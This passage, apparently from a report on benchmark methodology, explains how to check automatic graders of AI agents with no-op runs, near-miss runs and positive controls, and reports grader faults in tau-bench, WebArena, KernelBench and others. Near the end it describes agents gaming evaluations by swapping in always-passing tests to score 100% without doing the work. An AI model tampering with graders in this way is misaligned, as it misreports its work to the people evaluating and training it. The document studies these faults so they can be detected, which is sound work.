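| Adjustment for latitude missing from the model but claimed in the paper | 90% | 77% | 77% | 97% | 100% |
| Main finding stated wrongly | 92% | 82% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
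| Tests that check nothing | 92% | 80% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93% | 83% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Causal claim for a model that estimates an association | 93% | 85% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Reference to a table that does not exist | 95% | 84% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Only the invented data lowered the average score substantially. Six of the seven graders gave that copy zero, and the average was 14% only because Haiku 4.5 gave it full marks. None of the other faults lowered the average by more than five percentage points.

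A judge that rejects a blank, or something close to one, may still miss ordinary faults. The copy with invented data resembles a null submission that claims the work was done, because it analyses data that nobody collected. A researcher who used only this copy would have concluded that six of the graders were very strict, but the same six took off an average of only 2.8 points when the paper misreported its main finding. The model judges described earlier also passed most of the faulty feedback on students' programs.

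The grading prompt probably made the invented data easier to catch. It listed four reasons for giving a project zero overall, including the use of simulated or generated data in the main paper, and the grader had to decide whether any applied. The other six faults were not on the list.

Haiku 4.5 gave full marks to all eight versions, but it was not an always-pass rater, since elsewhere in the study it gave zero to seven of the 21 first drafts it graded. Four of those seven were by other models, and no other grader gave any of the four zero. Haiku 4.5 was also lenient toward its own first drafts, giving them an average of 54%, compared with 2% from Opus 5.5 and 0% from GPT-6 Sol. Most of these drafts presented generated data as real. A floor check could miss a grader this erratic, depending on which nulls the grader received.

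Small drops in score in the table may be due to chance. When the same model graded the same project more than once, its scores differed by almost four points on average. With three gradings of each version, a typical grader's average could easily differ by three points between two identical projects. GPT-6 Sol's scores differed by only about two points, so the missing adjustment almost certainly caused its 15-point deduction. Opus 5.5 was about as consistent, but its average score was the same whether the main finding was right or wrong.

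A grader might notice a fault but deduct only a point or two, like the internists who noticed missing questions about medicines but did not write them down. A score that hardly changes therefore does not prove that the grader missed the fault. To find out whether the grader noticed it, researchers would need to read the comments as well as the scores.

The rubric may also have limited the deductions. It spread 108 points over 26 criteria, so a fault that affected only one or two of them could lower the score only slightly, even if it made the paper's conclusion false.

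## Automatic graders of AI agents that did nothing

Most benchmarks for AI agents grade the result of a run instead of the steps that led to it. If the task is to cancel a booking, the grader compares the final database with the one a correct cancellation would produce. If the task is to fix a bug, the grader runs tests on the edited code. This makes sense because agents can reach a correct result by different routes, and can say they have cancelled a booking without doing so.

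A no-op run leaves everything as it was at the start, so the grader should fail it on any task that requires a change.

### Requests that an agent should refuse

In τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents described earlier, the grader compares the final database with the one the reference actions produce. On some tasks it also checks whether the agent's messages contain certain text.

Some of the customers' requests are deliberately impossible, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The refund task also requires no particular text in the reply, so an agent that immediately ends the conversation passes without looking up the ticket or applying the airline's rules.

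*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%. Suppose another agent completes 8 of the 31 tasks that require some work and correctly refuses 10 of the 19 impossible requests. It scores 36%, which is worse than doing nothing. Reporting the two groups separately would make the difference clear, because the do-nothing agent would score 0% on the tasks that require work and 100% on the impossible requests, while the other agent would score 26% and 53%.

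τ-bench also has a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task would score only 13% when *k* is 4. The do-nothing agent scores 38% for any *k*, because it does exactly the same thing every time. The reliability measure therefore makes it look even better than the ordinary score does.

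Another agent, which printed the whole database in its reply, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because a few tasks only check whether some text from the database appears in the agent's messages.

### Empty replies and constant answers

WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, has a similar problem. Some of its tasks have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the language model that judges the replies accepts an empty one. An agent that searched properly and found nothing therefore gets the same verdict as one that never opened a page. If agents had to state that there is no answer, an empty reply would fail, but an agent could still write that statement without searching.

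KernelBench tests whether models can write programs for graphics processors by comparing the programs' output with the correct output on random inputs. One of its functions, relu(*x* − 2), is zero whenever *x* is 2 or less. If all the test inputs are below 2, a program that ignores its input and returns zeros will pass. Including inputs above 2 could fix this.

That would not work for another of the functions, mean(softmax(*x*)). Softmax turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A program that ignores the values and returns 1/*n* is correct for every input, so the designers would have to replace the task.

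A benchmark's users could spot such problems more easily if its developers published the score of an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* recommends this in a checklist for designers. Of the ten benchmarks it assessed, nine reported no score for a trivial agent. The paper gave the tenth, GAIA, credit for reporting the results of a search engine.

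A checklist does not replace testing a benchmark with an agent that does nothing, however. On their project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues rank the ten benchmarks by overall checklist score. τ-bench comes fourth, with 65.4 out of 100, even though an agent that did nothing beat a GPT-4o agent on its airline tasks.

### Building wrong runs from the reference solution

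According to *Veritas*, published in November 2026, τ-bench has since gone through an outside audit and a repair. But do-nothing runs could still pass some tasks in its successor, τ²-bench. The study's main purpose was to have language models write graders. To check these graders, the researchers needed official verdicts they could trust, so they audited the official graders first.

The study used the 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. Each task has a reference solution, which is a list of actions. A program can use this list to make other runs, and how it makes each run determines the correct verdict.

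| Run | How the program makes it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | carries out every action | pass |
| No-op run | carries out none | fail |
| Near-miss | leaves out one action, or changes one value slightly | fail |
| Equivalent | adds something harmless, such as an extra lookup | pass |

These runs form a ladder like those described earlier, with the addition of a second correct solution. The official graders gave these results:

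| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict on every run | 89 |
| Failed the no-op run but passed at least one near-miss | 33 |
| No-op run passed the database comparison | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the grader caught an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped a required step or got one value slightly wrong would have passed about half the time. A researcher who used only no-op runs would have approved the graders for 122 tasks, but more than a quarter of those graders accept wrong work.

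The 24 tasks in the last row are the airline tasks described earlier, where the correct solution is to change nothing. An agent that did nothing would get full marks on 23 of them, about 16% of the whole set. No grader rejected an equivalent run.

Before using a task, the researchers put its grader and its set of runs through five tests, which they call gates:

1. The grader passes the reference solution on the researchers' own system.
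2. The grader passes some of the runs and fails others.
3. If the researchers delete one of the grader's checks, at least one run gets a different verdict.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the run or the grader is at fault.
5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

The second gate would catch a grader that passes or fails everything. The third tests the runs more than the grader, because if removing a check makes no difference, none of the runs has tested that check. The fifth catches unstable tests. When the researchers applied the gates to 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, two tasks received verdicts that varied across repetitions.

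Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, which test agents on command-line and scientific work, supply the reference solution as a script instead of a list of actions. The researchers cut these scripts short, as described earlier, and also damaged output files, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a record. Some results were still correct, so the researchers ran the official tests and then examined the surprising passes by hand.

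The no-op run failed on all 72 usable tasks. On nine of them, though, the official tests accepted a damaged result that broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers could not use 33 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, mostly because the reference solution did not pass on their system.

### Grading each task with and without the fix

The simplest version of this procedure is the both-ways check described earlier, which needs only two runs per task. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, used it before testing small coding agents on bugs in public Python projects. Nguyen graded each of 580 tasks once with the reference patch (the known correct change to the code) and once with no patch. All 580 passed with the reference patch, and Nguyen removed the one that also passed with no patch.

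This is a far better result than that of the code-checking study described earlier, whose tests passed unchanged code 58% of the time.

One bad task in 580 adds only 0.17 percentage points to an agent's score, but the effect is larger in a small sample. Nguyen used 48 tasks to choose between versions of an agent, so one bad task would add 2.1 points. It would usually raise both versions' scores equally, so it would not create a false difference between them, but it would waste one of the 48 tasks.

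For a coding benchmark, the routine is:

1. Restore the original code, apply the reference patch and run the grader, which should pass it.
2. Restore the original code again, change nothing and run the grader, which should fail it.
3. Repair or remove any task that gives another result.
4. Repeat the first three steps whenever the grader, the machine or the surrounding software changes.

The last step is necessary because a grader that works on one machine may not work on another. Nguyen later moved the agents into isolated containers and repeated both runs on 481 tasks. Every reference patch passed and every empty patch failed.

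Grading takes much less time than running agents. In one of Nguyen's timing tests, grading took about ten seconds per task, while the agents worked for three to four minutes. At those speeds, grading 580 tasks twice, one at a time, would take a little over three hours, while running one agent once on every task would take more than a day.

### Tests that pass because nothing ran

Some tests check that something did not happen, and software that does nothing usually passes them. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a vacuous pass in *Doc2Harness*. Similarly, a blank answer earns points under a rubric that rewards not recommending antibiotics.

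One benchmark requires language models to write the software that lets a coding agent read files and run commands. The file-reading tool must not open files outside the agent's working folder. The test for this uses a symlink, a small file that redirects to another file, here one outside the folder. The test passes if the outside file's contents do not appear in the messages that the software sends to the language model. Software that blocks the forbidden file passes, but so does software whose reading tool is broken and cannot open anything.

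Ge and colleagues therefore add positive controls, which are companion tests in which something has to appear. There are three kinds:

- **Channel:** The tool reads an ordinary file, and its contents must reach the language model. Otherwise their absence in the main test would mean nothing.
- **Same form:** The software opens the same symlink with a shell command, which the rule does not cover. The outside file must be readable this way, or there was nothing to block.
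- **Reverse:** The tool reads a symlink to a file inside the working folder, which the rule allows. The contents must appear, because software that refuses all symlinks has not recognised the forbidden one.

The symlink test uses the second and third kinds of control. It does not need the first, because contents that appear in the reverse control have also reached the language model. Passing a control earns no points, but if a control fails, the main test counts as failed regardless of its own result. Of the 328 tests, 130 have at least one control.

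A drawback is that software can lose several points for one fault. The control that confirms an outside file is readable applies to six tests, so software that fails it loses all six. That may be fair, since none of the six would show that the software had blocked anything, but it makes the score depend partly on how many tests share a control.

The same method would suit a test of whether an agent leaks private data. An agent that never starts work leaks nothing, so researchers should also check that it completed a task that required reading the data.

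A test that checks whether something is present can also pass when the agent has done nothing, if the starting files already contain it. *Veritas* describes a TB-Science task in which the agent has to write a program that locates damage on a square metal plate from ultrasound signals. The starting files include a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. One grader written by a language model only checked that the answer was a valid point on the plate, so it passed the placeholder. Graders produced by two other grader-writing systems had the same flaw.

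The official tests included a check for this placeholder. A better generated grader simulated damage at three known points and required the program to locate each to within 3 cm. The centre was 5.7 cm from all three, so the placeholder failed.

### When a grader reads the reference solution

A correct grader can still produce wrong results if other software uses it in a way its designers did not expect. Chen found such a fault after running four agents on retail tasks from τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring function works in three steps:

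1. It takes a hash (a short code calculated from the data) of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database, carries out the reference solution and takes a second hash.
3. It compares the two hashes and returns a verdict.

The verdict is correct, but the function leaves the database in the state produced by the reference solution. This caused no problem in τ-bench's own software, which never read the database again. Chen's software scored each run a second time, after the session had ended. The first step then read the reference solution's database instead of the agent's, so the two hashes matched whatever the agent had done.

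Chen could not repeat the original runs because model providers do not guarantee that a model will stay the same, so he or she replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. The replay exactly reproduced all 33,402 recorded replies from the benchmark's tools, which is good evidence that it was accurate. Over 4,320 runs, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate |
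|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The fault also changed the order of the agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had led by a margin too small to be meaningful, and after the correction it was third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. The top two were too close to separate. The correction changed no run from a fail to a pass, as expected if the fault could only help the agents.

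A no-op run can expose a faulty grader because, on a task that requires a change, it has no legitimate way to pass. Chen constructed a run in which the agent changed nothing and said goodbye. The faulty system passed it on the database comparison, and the repaired one did not. A success rate of 94.3% might not have raised suspicion, because good agents could plausibly have earned it. Reference solutions would not have exposed the fault, because they pass with or without it.

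The no-op run has to go through the same software as the real runs. If Chen had tested it only in τ-bench's own software, it would have failed correctly and the fault would have gone unnoticed. Grading the run twice would also have exposed the fault, because the run would have failed the first time and passed the second. The fix was to save the agent's database before running the reference solution and restore it afterwards.

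In Chen's experiment with planted faults, described earlier, one of the eight checks required graders to fail runs that accomplished nothing or only stated the answers. It was the only check to detect 15 of the combinations of fault and grader, more than any other check detected alone. The check was essential for finding graders that passed every run or ignored the database. Chen chose the faults, so the count does not show how often real graders have them.

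All eight checks together missed three of 57 combinations. In all three, the grader suppressed an internal error. Chen could not apply the checks to a second benchmark because that benchmark's software produces the correct final state only during its own runs.

### What no-op runs miss

DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, has hand-written graders that *Veritas* calls the strongest official ones it examined. *Veritas* removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch for each of 106 tasks. On 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. A no-op run cannot reveal this kind of fault because it leaves out the whole patch.

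The figure of 36 may be somewhat high, because a block of changes can contain something the task did not need. When the researchers removed single lines, patches got full marks on 50 tasks, but in at least 18 the missing line was only a comment or documentation. This is partly why they reported the result for whole blocks.

Graders can also accept work that has the right form but meaningless contents. One task in Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, asks for an analysis of how long patients survive. The grader checks the text of the analysis script for five patterns but never runs the script. It passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

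The graders that language models wrote for *Veritas* had the opposite problem. The table shows how some of them did on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. The language model GLM-5.2 wrote all the graders in the table, using different agent software. A missing verdict counts as wrong.

| Software used to write the graders | No-op runs failed | Cut or damaged results failed | Reference solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
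| Gemini CLI | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| Codex CLI | 94% | 91% | 36% |
| Veritas | 97% | 89% | 45% |
| Claude Code with Veritas's additions | 100% | 94% | 52% |

Veritas's graders failed 32 of the 33 no-op runs but passed only 15 of the 33 reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of this low pass rate, because only seven of the 189 runs they graded had no verdict.

The way the researchers produced the graders probably contributed to this result. They told the language model writing the graders that a run that does nothing must fail. They also tried each new grader on a result known to be wrong, such as the task's starting state, and if the grader passed it, they had the model rewrite the grader once. They could not make the same correction for graders that were too strict, because the model was not allowed to see the reference solution. The reference solutions were therefore an independent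 test of these graders, but the no-op runs were not.

Graders this strict would seriously distort a benchmark. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks, and the Veritas graders pass 45% of its correct work, as they did with the reference solutions, and 11% of its incorrect work, as they did with the damaged results. The agent would score 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.11, or about 31%. If developers used the same graders for training, the agent would get no reward for more than half of its correct solutions.

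A grader can also pass every reference solution and still be too strict. Bercovich (2026) reports in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* often seeing tests so closely tied to the reference solution that any other correct approach would fail. In one task, the agent had to set file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. One set of tests checked whether the right people could do so, and another inspected the permission settings directly. An agent that achieved the same result with slightly different settings might fail the second set. Detecting this fault requires a second correct solution that differs from the reference. The equivalent runs on τ²-bench tested this only mildly, since they differed from the reference solution by something as small as an extra lookup.

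An agent can also do none of the work and interfere with the grader instead. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's system. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* points out that the password did not prevent an agent from replacing files in the archive. An agent could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without completing a job. *Veritas* cites a similar attack that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

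A no-op run would correctly fail on these benchmarks because it doesn't tamper with the tests. To find the weakness, researchers need a null submission that attacks the grader. Bercovich suggests asking an agent to cheat on each task and checking which attempts succeed. An audit of five benchmarks for command-line agents found that agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks.
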